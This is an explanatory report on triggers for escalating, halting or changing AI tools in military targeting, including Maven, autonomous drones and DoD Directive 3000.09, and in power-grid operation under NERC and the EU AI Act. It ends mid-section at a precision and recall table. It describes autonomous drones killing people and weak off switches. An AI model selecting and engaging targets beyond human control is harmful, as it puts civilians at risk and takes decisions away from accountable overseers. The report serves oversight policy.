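# When to escalate, halt or change AI systems used in military targeting and power grid management

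## What AI does in targeting and in running power grids

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to find and rank targets. Electricity grid operators use it mostly to forecast, occasionally to advise, and in research to control equipment. Mistakes in this work can kill people or black out a region. In both sectors, the people in charge can decide in advance how to respond when the software goes wrong. They can require someone to escalate, which means passing a decision to a person with more authority or information; to halt the software, so that it no longer influences action; or to change its model, data, settings or permitted uses. A trigger is a rule that ties an observed condition to one of these actions. Whether anyone can write a good trigger depends on what the software does, who is watching it and how soon they learn of its errors.

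### From sensor to strike

Soldiers often call the series of steps a target passes through the kill chain. US doctrine for targets that turn up at short notice names six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Suppose a drone films a truck under some trees. An analyst or a program notices the truck in the footage (detection), then establishes what it is and whose it is (identification), perhaps by comparing the footage with satellite images and intercepted radio traffic. Because aircraft and munitions are scarce, staff weigh the truck against other possible targets and match it with a weapon (ranking). A commander, often with a lawyer at hand, decides whether the truck is a lawful military objective and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage (approval). After the strike, analysts study new images and other intelligence to judge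 what the weapon hit and whether the target still functions (damage assessment).

AI entered this chain near the start. In April 2017 the US Department of Defense set up a team for "algorithmic warfare", better known as Project Maven. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) describes how the department worked with Google and used convolutional neural networks, which are suited to images, to recognise and classify targets in more battlefield data than analysts could handle. The software company Palantir later took over the project, and its product, the Maven Smart System, now does much more than detect targets. It combines separate systems, data streams and intelligence for commanders and greatly speeds up targeting, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). The Pentagon's AI chief has said it replaced "six, eight, ten" older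 data systems, as reported in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). This breadth makes Maven harder to halt than a detector alone, which analysts could replace by going back to looking at video. A headquarters that switches off Maven may lose much of its view of the battlefield along with the faulty part.

Other software acts later in the targeting process. Mishra and colleagues describe how Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems use satellite imagery, intercepted communications and drone footage to support targeting. They also mention tools built to reduce civilian harm, which look for people passing through an area or for the visual symbols that mark humanitarian sites, and can pause an engagement when a risk factor appears. This pause is already a small trigger, carried out by a device instead of a person.

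Maven has grown quickly. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) described a five-year contract meant to bring it to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US operations in a region or a function. In January 2026 it had about 50,000 users. By September, after the United States had gone to war with Iran in Operation Epic Fury, it had more than 100,000, a senior Pentagon official told the conference that Harper covered. Another official there, Cameron Stanley, credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) gave a peak of more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

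These numbers measure only pace, not how often the software was right. They come largely from officials with a programme to promote, and they do not separate targets an algorithm proposed from those analysts had listed years earlier. Still, they show roughly how little time a person could have had for each recommendation unless the staff was very large. The Pentagon has moved to make Maven a permanent, separately budgeted programme, and other governments are buying it. Poland, for example, has signed a contract (Adamowski, *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI*, 2026).

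### Who or what selects the target

Officials describe Maven as a decision-support system that makes recommendations and leaves the decision to a person. The Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, Directive 3000.09, sets out separate categories for weapons. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or the specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects its own targets while a person watches. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator action. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) matches these to the common phrases "human in the loop" (semi-autonomous), "on the loop" (supervised) and "out of the loop" (autonomous), and says the supervisor can monitor and halt an engagement. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points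 out that, contrary to a number of news reports, US policy does not prohibit "out of the loop" weapons.

Real weapons don't fit the categories well. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes several examples. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on airfields deep inside Russia, operators chose the final target groups on their screens, but the drones could adjust their flight after losing the radio link and pick out targets with onboard vision. The Altius drones of the US company Anduril can reportedly carry out a whole mission unaided, but the firm's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each target. A weapon like this changes category when someone changes a setting or an order, without any new hardware.

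Russia's V2U, a drone that loiters over an area before diving on a target, can reportedly find, select and attack with no operator involved. Sources disagree on whether it is the first weapon to do so. Just Security notes that Israel's Harpy, which has hunted radar emitters since the early 1990s, arguably already met the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a weapon and that Russia has come closest, but later refers to Russia "already fielding fully autonomous systems". Because specialists can use the term inconsistently even within one paper, a trigger that takes effect when a weapon "acts autonomously" would leave room for dispute over when it applies. The trigger would have to name an observable event, such as the loss of the link to the operator.

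Even the limits of the semi-autonomous category are unclear. Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation spotted by reconnaissance 20 minutes earlier. When the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. Just Security finds it uncertain whether the drones may then search for the tanks one by one, since the operator selected a formation that no longer exists.

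DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reported that the directive leaves out systems that do not count as "weapon systems". On its 2023 wording, it therefore does not cover decision-support software that proposes targets, however much weight the proposals carry. CSIS argues that this is backwards, because the decision to kill increasingly takes shape in the software that fuses sensor feeds and assigns targets, and the drone only carries it out. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year. Even if CSIS is right about the software, a broader definition may be a poor remedy, because one wide enough to cover anything whose output can lead to a strike would take in a great deal of ordinary intelligence work.

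### How a power grid works

A grid connects power stations to customers through high-voltage lines. It stores very little energy compared with what customers use, so generation has to match consumption from moment to moment. Frequency, the number of cycles the alternating current completes each second, measures that balance. It is normally 60 cycles a second (60 hertz) in North America and 50 in Europe. When customers take more power than generators supply, the difference is drawn from the motion of the heavy spinning machines in power stations. The machines slow down, and frequency falls everywhere on the connected grid at once.

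When a grid suddenly loses generation, its frequency begins to fall at a rate of *fP*/2*E*, where *P* is the shortfall in power, *E* is the energy stored in all the spinning machines and *f* is the normal frequency. For example, if a 60-hertz grid with 250 gigawatt-seconds of stored energy loses 2.5 gigawatts of generation, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors, its frequency begins to drop at 0.3 hertz per second. In Texas, automatic relays start to disconnect customers at 59.3 hertz. With no response from other generators, the grid in this example would reach that point in a little over two seconds. No person can act in that time, so the first response to a large loss has always been automatic.

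Voltage, the electrical pressure that drives current, is more local. It can sag in one district while the rest of the grid is healthy, and if it sags too far it can collapse. Lines can carry only so much current, because current heats a line, and a hot line stretches and hangs lower until it touches a tree or protective equipment disconnects it. Operators cannot simply steer power around a problem, because power divides among all available paths according to their electrical properties. When one line fails, the others pick up its load almost instantly, and if that overloads a second line, and then a third, the failure cascades.

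The central rule of grid operation, which engineers call N-1, is that the grid must always be able to survive the loss of any one element, such as a line, a transformer or a generator. Control-room computers repeatedly simulate such losses, and operators adjust generation whenever a simulated loss would break a limit. After a real loss, the grid may no longer be able to survive another, so operators have limited time to respond. When they exceed a limit whose breach could set off cascading failures, the standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) require them to get back within it in at most 30 minutes.

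*Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (Walter, Cabezas and colleagues, 2024) describes how PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 US states and the District of Columbia, responded to a windstorm in 2022. PJM faced 16 transmission outages at once in the area of one utility, American Electric Power, and had to guard against ten further possible failures. Its tools and procedures were suited to a single failure that overloads a single element, but the storm had caused multiple failures and overloads. PJM told the utility to cut off some customers before anything else broke, because the risk of cascading failures was too high.

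The people who make such decisions sit in control rooms. PJM's include reliability engineers, meteorologists, generation dispatchers, master dispatchers and shift supervisors. Measurements from power stations and substations arrive every few seconds, and automatic controls adjust some generators just as often. Market software sends new output levels to power stations about every five minutes, and dispatchers handle the rest, often by telephone. A reliability coordinator oversees the individual utilities and has the highest authority for keeping a wide area's grid running. It monitors its neighbours' systems as well as its own, and it can order a generator to raise output or a utility to disconnect customers. PJM has this role in its territory, and the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) has it for most of Texas.

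### AI in the control room

Grid operators use AI daily for forecasting. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes two working tools. One predicts how much charge Texas's grid batteries will hold, in total and individually. The other predicts the consumption of large flexible loads, which are big customers that can raise or cut their demand at will. Every hour, both tools produce new forecasts for the next two hours (in five-minute steps), the next day and the next week. The main forecast is the average of seven models, and a separate neural network adds another for some extreme weather. A bad forecast leads dispatchers to hold too little or too much generation ready, but does no direct damage.

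Tools that flag a problem or suggest an action go a step further, and their use is less well documented. In August 2025, ERCOT was still developing a tool to catch errors in the data behind market prices. It listed two more ambitious ideas only as possibilities: machine learning to speed up the calculations that keep power flows secure, and large language models that would read grid measurements and recommend emergency actions, including which customers to disconnect.

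PJM took some experiments further before stopping them. A model that forecast the exchange of power with neighbouring grids did very well in tests on some connections, but PJM ended the project because no one was assigned to maintain it. Another model accurately spotted unusual patterns of demand as a storm crossed the territory, but it didn't help dispatchers decide how to respond. PJM also tried a model that reads outage tickets to tell when new equipment is about to go live, but left the task to people because the text needed so much preparation, which differed for each company that sent tickets. The windstorm prompted a more promising method, which works out how many customers to disconnect to relieve several overloads together and offers alternative choices of local lines. It passed its tests, but Walter and colleagues report from internal discussion that an operator would have to verify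 each plan before PJM sent it to a utility.

Direct control is at the top of the scale. Machines have controlled grid equipment for generations. A protective relay, for example, disconnects a faulty line in a fraction of a second without human approval. But a relay follows fixed settings that an engineer can read, unlike a trained model. Neither ERCOT nor PJM describes a trained model that operates grid equipment by itself. Much of the work on such models is done in simulation. Researchers at PNNL, the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, have worked on emergency control by deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error which actions stabilize a simulated grid. Protection engineering offers slightly more evidence of real use. IEEE PSRC's *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Power System Protection* includes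 a real-life example, but lists the detection of faint, high-resistance faults and the early warning of slow voltage collapse under "emerging applications".

The US military has made AI recommendations available to 100,000 people during a war, while two of the largest American grid operators were still using AI mostly for forecasting in 2024 and 2025. This is surely partly because a grid operator already has tools that work and must answer to its customers the same day if something goes wrong.

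### What monitoring means in each

Officials in both sectors like to say that people monitor these systems. The word covers several different jobs.

In targeting, people supervise individual weapons most closely. CSIS describes a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike mission in which three to six people work with one drone to hit one target. A pilot flies the drone, an operator watches the sensor and jamming feeds, an engineer prepares the payload and a commander decides whether to engage. The commander can call off the attack until the last moments if the radio link holds. With decision-support software, an analyst or commander sees each recommendation as it comes up and can reject it, but sees the battlefield through the tool and judges one target at a time. To notice that the tool is making more errors than last month, someone would have to collect and compare the outcomes of many recommendations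 made to many users. CSIS includes systematic post-mission analysis among the things the US military should build around its AI, which suggests that the practice is not yet well established.

Grid operators come closer to monitoring the software itself, because they can soon compare each hour's forecast with actual demand. A dispatcher who distrusts a forecast can ignore it and keep more generation in reserve. But monitoring depends on the staff assigned to it. After a member's default caused large losses, PJM built a model to flag unusual bids in one of its financial markets and displayed the results on dashboards for analysts. Walter and colleagues report that the analysts were volunteers who had other jobs and were not always available. PJM also had no set procedure for responding when the model flagged something.

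The sectors differ most in how soon errors are discovered. On the grid, errors that threaten the power supply show up nearly immediately. A dispatcher whose demand forecast for 6 p.m. is two gigawatts too low will know it at 6 p.m., because instruments show the actual load and frequency within seconds. Other errors can take much longer to find. ERCOT concedes that some of the pricing errors it wants to catch could go unnoticed for over six months, because they corrupt market data without disturbing the physical balance of supply and demand.

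A strike does not by itself show whether the target was correctly identified. Aerial images can show that a roof has fallen in, but they seldom show who was under it, and a burnt-out truck looks much the same whether it carried missiles or food. Investigators need people on the ground, usually in territory the enemy holds, and at 340 targets a day they would have a great many sites to visit. Strikes that kill enough people to draw the world's attention do lead to an inquiry, but the findings can take months. Newsweek reported that by 26 November 2026, almost nine months after the war with Iran began, the Pentagon had still not released its findings on the strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. There will never be an inquiry into most of the other 13,000 targets.

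## What a trigger consists of, and what current rules specify

A good trigger specifies in advance what counts as unreliable performance, how long to wait, who should stop the tool and when to bring it back. "Stop using the tool if it becomes unreliable" is a sensible instruction, but it leaves the people on shift to decide these things themselves, possibly in the middle of a storm or an air campaign.

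### The six parts

Suppose a control room relies on an AI forecast of electricity demand and adopts this rule, invented for illustration. If the forecast misses actual demand by more than 3% for three hours in a row, the shift supervisor must switch to an older statistical forecast within 15 minutes. The AI forecast keeps running in the background and may return to use once an engineer has found the cause of the misses and its error has stayed below 2% for 24 hours.

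This rule has all six parts of a trigger. The measured quantity is the forecast error, and the threshold is 3%. The time window sets how long the error must last (three hours) and how long the supervisor has to respond (15 minutes). The required action is the switch to the older forecast, and the responsible person is the shift supervisor. The condition for return to normal is a diagnosis and a full day of good forecasts.

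A trigger must use a quantity that someone can observe soon enough to act on. Forecast error easily meets this requirement, but the share of targets that a tool has misidentified does not, because a strike seldom reveals who or what it hit. A targeting staff would need a substitute, such as how often analysts disagree with the tool when they check a random sample of its recommendations. Analysts who look at the same blurred image as the tool can make the same mistake, though, so a low rate of disagreement would not prove that the tool was right.

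The time window prevents a trigger from taking effect after every isolated error. If a forecast that is working normally misses by more than 3% in one hour out of 20, a trigger that needed only one bad hour would take effect about 36 times a month. If bad hours occurred independently, a trigger that needed three in a row would take effect about once a year. In practice it would do so more often, since a heatwave can spoil a whole afternoon of forecasts, but the supervisor would still have far fewer interruptions. The drawback is that a broken forecast stays in use for at least three hours.

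The responsible person should hold a post that is staffed on every shift. If a rule names only "the utility", it doesn't identify who must switch the system off at three in the morning. Where no person can act fast enough, a device can take the role, as relays in Texas do when they disconnect customers when grid frequency falls to 59.3 hertz.

People who write rules easily forget to specify when a tool can return to normal use. Without that condition, the tool may stay off for months because nobody wants to sign off on its return, or impatient operators may turn it back on before the fault is fixed. Setting the return condition at 2% instead of 3% also keeps the forecast from repeatedly switching on and off when its error hovers around the threshold.

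The six parts need not all be in one document. A law can specify the action and leave the number to the operator, who knows the equipment. That works as long as someone is required to write the number down before anyone needs it.

### Rules that resemble triggers

An alarm alerts people to a condition but does not require them to act. PJM's model for flagging unusual market bids was an alarm because it came with no set response. An alarm can become part of a trigger if a rule specifies what action must follow and names who must take it.

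An off switch makes a halt possible but doesn't settle when anyone must use it. In a crisis, the person at the switch has strong reasons to wait, since stopping a system that turns out to be working properly is a visible mistake, and others may blame that person for whatever goes wrong while it is off. A trigger spreads the blame more fairly, because the person who halts the system is following a rule.

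A duty to report incidents usually begins after the harm has happened. Reports can lead to better rules later, but the system that caused the incident may legally keep running while its owner prepares the report. US law on autonomous weapons offers an example. The Pentagon can waive its senior review of a new weapon in urgent cases, and AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* records that Congress has legislated on the notification of these waivers. According to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, the Pentagon must describe the weapon, the reason for the waiver and how long it expects the waiver to last. This duty informs Congress that a safeguard is missing but does not stop the weapon from being used.

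A trigger for a targeting or grid system has to concern how the system performs in its actual job. Limits on a model's capabilities address a different danger. AI developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI have policies that call for stronger safeguards once tests show that a model can do something dangerous, such as help to make a biological weapon. A program that mistakes buses for tanks would stay below any such limit, because its fault is a lack of capability.

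### Complete triggers on the grid

NERC's standards for the North American grid include triggers with all six parts. The strictest is the 30-minute rule for interconnection reliability operating limits, which guard against cascading failures. Suppose the lines into a city can together carry 2,000 megawatts before the failure of one would endanger the whole region. If the flow exceeds that limit, the reliability coordinator must act, or direct others to act, to bring it back down. Each limit has its own deadline of at most 30 minutes. Under this rule, the grid is back to normal when the flow is below the limit again.

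NERC's standard sets the longest permissible delay and requires others to supply the value of each limit, such as the 2,000 megawatts in this example. Engineers calculate these values from simulated failures and give them to the control rooms, and the values change as lines go out of service. A regulator of AI tools could likewise set the longest permissible delay and require others to supply an error rate suited to each tool.

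Another NERC trigger is more explicit about the return to normal, which requires restoring the operator's reserve as well as the grid's frequency. If a sudden failure removes at least 800 megawatts of generation in Texas, the grid operator, ERCOT, has 15 minutes to restore the balance between supply and demand. It then has 90 more minutes to rebuild the reserve that the failure used up, so that it can withstand another large failure.

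NERC also sets numerical thresholds for reporting. When a staffed control centre completely loses its ability to monitor or control the grid for 30 continuous minutes, the operator must report it within 24 hours or by the end of the next business day, whichever is later. This duty is precise and easy to audit, but it does not require any change to the equipment that failed.

None of these rules mentions AI, and all of them concern the state of the grid or the control centre. A demand forecast could deteriorate for months, and cost customers a good deal of money in unneeded reserves, without bringing the grid near any of the limits. NERC's standards on real-time monitoring and analysis come closest to covering a tool's performance. Operators must assess the state of the grid at least once every 30 minutes. They must also have a procedure for judging the quality of the data and analysis they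 use, showing that quality to staff and dealing with problems. If an AI tool took over part of the assessment, this procedure would have to cover it. But operators choose their own criteria for quality, and a tool could meet the 30-minute deadline even if its answers were wrong.

One defence of this arrangement is that grid rules apply to anything that threatens the supply, whether a lightning strike, a tired dispatcher or a neural network, and that writing separate rules for every kind of software would be impractical. This defence is fairly convincing for forecasts, because dispatchers hold reserves against bad ones and see the error within hours. It is much weaker for a tool that operators consult only in emergencies, such as the method PJM tested for choosing which customers to disconnect. The first sign that such a tool had failed might be a breached limit when the grid was least able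 to tolerate it. Operators would need an earlier trigger, based on how the tool performed in drills or simulations.

### AI law and guidance for critical infrastructure

The European Union's AI Act (2024) applies to the tools themselves and treats AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in the management or operation of the electricity supply. According to the Act's preamble, a safety component directly protects the infrastructure or people, but the infrastructure can function without it. Software that detects a dangerous fault would probably count, but an ordinary demand forecast probably would not, even though a grid operator uses it every hour.

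Developers of high-risk systems must design them so that the people overseeing them can intervene or use a stop button or something similar to halt them in a safe state. The safe state matters because a grid controller that freezes halfway through a switching sequence could do more damage than one that carries on. On its own, this requirement provides a way to stop a system but doesn't specify when to use it.

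The Act comes closer to specifying a trigger in its duties for organisations that use high-risk AI. They must monitor the system, and if they have reason to consider that it may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when used according to its instructions, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. This specifies the action and makes an organisation responsible for it, but it doesn't set a measured quantity or a condition for resuming use. A cautious lawyer and a busy control room operator could also disagree about when there is "reason to consider" that a risk exists.

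Providers could fill most of these gaps. The Act requires them to test high-risk systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds chosen beforehand, and to state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. Users must follow those instructions. If a provider's instructions required a grid operator to stop the system when its error stayed above 3% for three hours, the operator would be legally bound to do so without any change to the Act. But providers have little commercial reason to be so exact, because customers could use a published threshold against them.

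Under the Act, a provider normally has up to 15 days to report a serious incident after learning of it, 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The word "irreversible" may exclude most blackouts, since power is usually restored. A blackout that caused deaths or serious damage to property would still count as a serious incident under other parts of the definition.

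These duties for critical infrastructure were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest. The Act, Europe's most detailed law on stopping AI, does not cover AI that armed forces use exclusively for military purposes, such as targeting systems.

Elsewhere, grid operators mostly have guidance. In May 2025 Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain, published advice on the ethical use of AI. Ofgem asks companies to aim for results that are safe, secure, fair and environmentally sustainable, but lets them choose how to measure those results. In December 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and several allied agencies issued principles for AI in operational technology, meaning the computers that run physical equipment. The agencies advise operators to keep people involved in important decisions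 and to build in failsafes so that the equipment can keep running safely when the AI fails. This is good engineering advice, but an operator could follow all of it without writing down a threshold.

The AI Risk Management Framework (2023) from NIST, the US standards institute, is a little more specific. NIST asks organisations to assign responsibility for overriding, disengaging or deactivating an AI system whose performance is inconsistent with its intended use, but deliberately lets them decide how much risk to tolerate. It could hardly set a common limit in a voluntary document meant for hospitals and banks as well as power companies. A grid regulator has a narrower job and could require each operator to file its own thresholds, much as NERC requires engineers to supply operating limits.

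### The Pentagon's directive

The most developed public rule for weapons is the U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (January 2023 version). Under one clause, which works much like a trigger, a weapon should complete its engagements within a timeframe, a geographic area and any other constraints that match the intentions of the commander and operator. If it cannot, it must terminate the engagement or get more input from an operator before continuing.

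A weapon can measure time and position, and commanders can set the thresholds for each mission. The directive also specifies the action: the weapon must itself either end the engagement or request permission from the operator to continue. If the operator grants permission, the weapon returns to normal operation. The directive sets no deadline for the operator's reply or for ending the engagement. A weapon that has lost its radio link cannot request permission, so it would have to end the engagement.

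Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, concludes from this clause that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons without limits on time and geographic area. Scharre led the group that drafted the original 2012 directive, which limited only the duration of an engagement. But such limits do not prevent the most dangerous errors. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, describes an attack near Bakhmut about two years earlier, in which a swarm of ten autonomous Ukrainian drones killed at least two soldiers. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, said of the area selected for such an attack, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." US policy does not bind Ukraine, but the case shows how little these limits can achieve. Drones could stay within the permitted area and time and still kill a farmer. To prevent this,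 a trigger would need to measure how well the drones recognise their targets.

The directive also requires less assurance than it once did that weapons will stay within their bounds. In the 2012 version, testing and training had to "ensure" that weapons would behave as required. Since 2023 they have had to "provide sufficient confidence", which Scharre calls a softer requirement. It is arguably more realistic, since no amount of testing can guarantee how a trained model will behave in a new place. But the directive gives no figure for sufficient confidence, so two testers could look at the same results and disagree about whether a weapon had passed.

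The directive also requires off switches. Operators must have clear procedures for activating and deactivating a weapon's functions, and the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which the directive incorporates, require the ability to deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour. Supervised autonomous weapons must allow an operator to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", but nobody has to define those levels in advance. Scharre also points out that under the 2012 rules, a supervised weapon could defend a base without special approval only if it was in the same place as people, who could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. The 2023 rules allow it to be elsewhere and to connect over a network, so an operator who loses the connection may also lose the off switch.

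The directive makes the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering responsible for overseeing "the establishment of minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons. Scharre expected this to help settle how safe and reliable a weapon must be before officials approve it. The directive contains no numbers, but that alone would not be a serious defect, since NERC's standard doesn't specify megawatts either. The important difference is that a NERC limit binds operators at all times and comes with a deadline, while the Pentagon's thresholds apply to development and testing. The directive does not require anyone to withdraw a weapon whose reliability later falls below the thresholds.

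After testing, the main safeguard is monitoring. Before the Pentagon fields a weapon that needs senior review, three senior officials must verify that someone will "identify and address" changes in the environment, the data inputs or the use of the weapon that could contribute to failures. For all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, the armed services must watch for changes that call for further tests. These are sensible things to watch, because a detector trained on images of desert vehicles may well struggle in snow, and a good monitoring team could notice the snow before any errors. Yet the directive does not require the unit to stop using the weapon while it awaits the new tests.

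The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review, including the check that monitoring is in place, in cases of urgent military need. The waiver does not cover the general requirement that weapons end engagements they cannot keep within bounds.

Software such as Maven that recommends targets falls outside the 2023 version of the directive, which therefore sets no trigger for it. The directive's best-known phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", is not much help either. According to Just Security, US diplomats told the UN in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately flexible because the right level depends on the setting. That is reasonable for a policy that covers everything from ship defences to small drones, but the person who plans a particular mission has to turn the phrase into limits, and the directive gives little guidance on how.

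The order of 5 June 2026 to update the directive was an opportunity to fill some of these gaps. However, the wider memorandum tells the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and reverses several of the Biden administration's oversight requirements, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). In a letter a week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon what would prevent harm to civilians in countries that host US forces, and how it would balance speed against the risk that an adversary manipulates weapons into causing friendly fire or civilian deaths. He asked for answers by 26 June.

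The update was still pending in late July, and its deadline was 3 September. To produce a complete trigger, any revision since then would need to add a measure of performance in service and a duty to act when that measure falls, not just adjust the definitions. The annual reviews, which CSIS describes as the directive's first fixed revision cycle, could keep the policy current, but a year is a long time to wait if a model in daily use is getting worse.

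Congress has been working on its own changes. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reported that the House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would extend the directive to mission planning. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change". The extension would cover much of the software that now falls outside the directive. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a Senate committee's draft that would write the phrase about human judgment into law. That would make it harder for a future administration to drop the phrase, but it wouldn't help operators apply it.

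### Allied policies and the UN text

Britain's rules are in Joint Service Publication 936, which covers defence AI in general, so it applies to decision-support software as well as weapons. It makes Responsible AI Senior Officers in the main parts of the Ministry of Defence answerable for how their organisations use AI. These are named people at a high level who do not work in targeting cells. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional discussion site, summarises the British standard as "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's as "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Neither phrase specifies when an officer should stop accepting a tool's recommendations.

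Australia's policy of March 2026 requires AI to be lawful and to follow the country's values-based principles, with proportionate controls. The Cove's article illustrates what is missing with a scene in a coalition headquarters. At 2.47 a.m. an allied country's model recommends a target with a confidence of 0.94. The Australian commander has 90 seconds to authorise the strike, and the legal officer has 30 seconds to advise. No procedure establishes whether Australian or allied standards apply, so the commander has to ask. The 0.94 looks like a measured quantity, but no rule attaches a consequence to it, so the commander could not say whether 0.84 would have required a different decision.

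The Cove's article proposes that Australia sort its targeting rules by phase, tempo and the role of the AI. Its categories would produce 45 combinations, and it leaves the rules for each to others. It also proposes a more concrete "second pair of eyes" rule that units could try immediately. A second officer would have to approve an AI recommendation if the expected civilian harm passed a threshold, or if the recommendation came from an ally. The unit would decide the threshold, the officer's rank and role, the longest acceptable delay and the form of the record. The rule therefore has nearly all the parts of an escalation trigger. It hardly needs a condition for returning to normal, because it applies to each decision separately.

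One weakness of the proposal is that its estimate of a strike's danger may come partly from the tool under suspicion. If the tool wrongly classifies a crowded building as empty, the estimate of expected harm falls and the second officer may never see the case. Sending all allied recommendations to the second officer would help with some of these errors. The article also suggests that units record the model, its confidence and the checks they made after each AI-supported strike, and that higher headquarters combine the records. The combined records could eventually show how well the tool performs, if someone also finds out what the strikes hit.

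International rules are at an earlier stage. A UN group of government experts agreed in a 2023 report that states should, where necessary, limit the types of target an autonomous weapon can engage and the duration, geographical scope and scale of its operation. Later drafts of the group's text add "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The limits resemble those in the Pentagon's directive but add target types and scale. A cap on scale could be valuable because it restricts the harm a faulty weapon can do before anyone notices the fault. But the 2023 report contains no figures and does not make a particular person responsible for halting a weapon.

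Castellanos-Jankiewicz urged governments to act decisively at a UN conference in Geneva in November 2026, pointing out that autonomous weapons had killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia that July. The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026) that the governments agreed to start developing rules and gave experts two years to draft them. They did not decide whether the rules would be binding. Armed forces that want triggers before late 2028 will have to write their own.

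The table shows what each rule specifies for each part of a trigger. "Open" means that the rule leaves that part to the organisation concerned or does not mention it.

| Rule | Measured quantity | Threshold | Time window | Required action | Responsible person | Return to normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NERC: gravest operating limits | Power flow or voltage | Calculated for each limit | 30 minutes at most | Bring the grid back within the limit | Reliability coordinator | Grid within the limit |
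| NERC: sudden loss of generation (Texas) | Generation lost | 800 megawatts | 15 minutes, then 90 | Restore balance, then reserves | ERCOT | Reserves rebuilt |
| NERC: loss of monitoring or control | State of the control centre | Complete loss | 30 minutes, then at least 24 hours to report | Report | Grid operator | Open |
| NERC: quality of real-time analysis | Open | Open | Open | Follow the operator's own procedure | Grid operator | Open |
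| EU AI Act: suspension | Open | "Reason to consider" that there is a risk | No "undue delay" in informing others | Suspend use and inform others | Organisation using the system | Open |
| EU AI Act: incidents | Harm | Serious incident | 2 to 15 days | Report | Provider | Open |
| Ofgem guidance | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| CISA principles | Open | Open | Open | Use failsafes | Open | Open |
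| NIST framework | Performance against intended use | Open | Open | Override, disengage or deactivate | Organisation must assign one | Open |
| Directive 3000.09: bounds on engagements | Time, place and other constraints | Set for the mission | Open | Terminate or obtain operator input | The weapon, then the operator | Operator's input |
| Directive 3000.09: monitoring | Changes in environment, data or use | Open | Open | "Address" the change or test again | Armed service that owns the weapon | Open |
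| JSP 936 | Open | Open | Open | Open | Senior officer answerable for AI | Open |
| Australian policy | Open | Open | Open | Apply proportionate controls | Open | Open |
| The Cove: proposed second approval | Expected civilian harm, or an allied source | Set by the unit | Set by the unit | Obtain a second approval | Officer of a set rank and role | Ends with the decision |
| UN experts' 2023 report | Target type, duration, area and scale | Open | Open | Limit the weapon's use | States | Open |

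## Performance deviations and how they are measured

A performance deviation is a measured departure from the level of performance that justified a system's approval. To detect one, an operator needs a reference level, such as the error rate in acceptance tests, and a way to observe later errors. Grid operators usually have both, but a targeting staff may have a reference level from before the war and almost no way to tell whether the system still meets it.

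### Two kinds of error

Suppose an air force uses an image-recognition tool to find missile launchers in drone footage of 10,000 large vehicles, of which 200 are launchers and 9,800 are ordinary trucks. Flagging a truck as a launcher is a false positive, and missing a launcher is a false negative. Precision is the share of flagged vehicles that are launchers, and recall is the share of launchers that the tool flags. Accuracy is the share of all 10,000 vehicles that the tool classifies correctly.

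| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers flagged | 180 | 70 |
| Launchers missed (false negatives) | 20 | 130 |
| Trucks flagged (false positives) | 130 | 20 |
| Trucks not flagged | 9,670 | 9,780 |
| Accuracy | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Precision | 58% | 78% |
| Recall | 90% | 35% |

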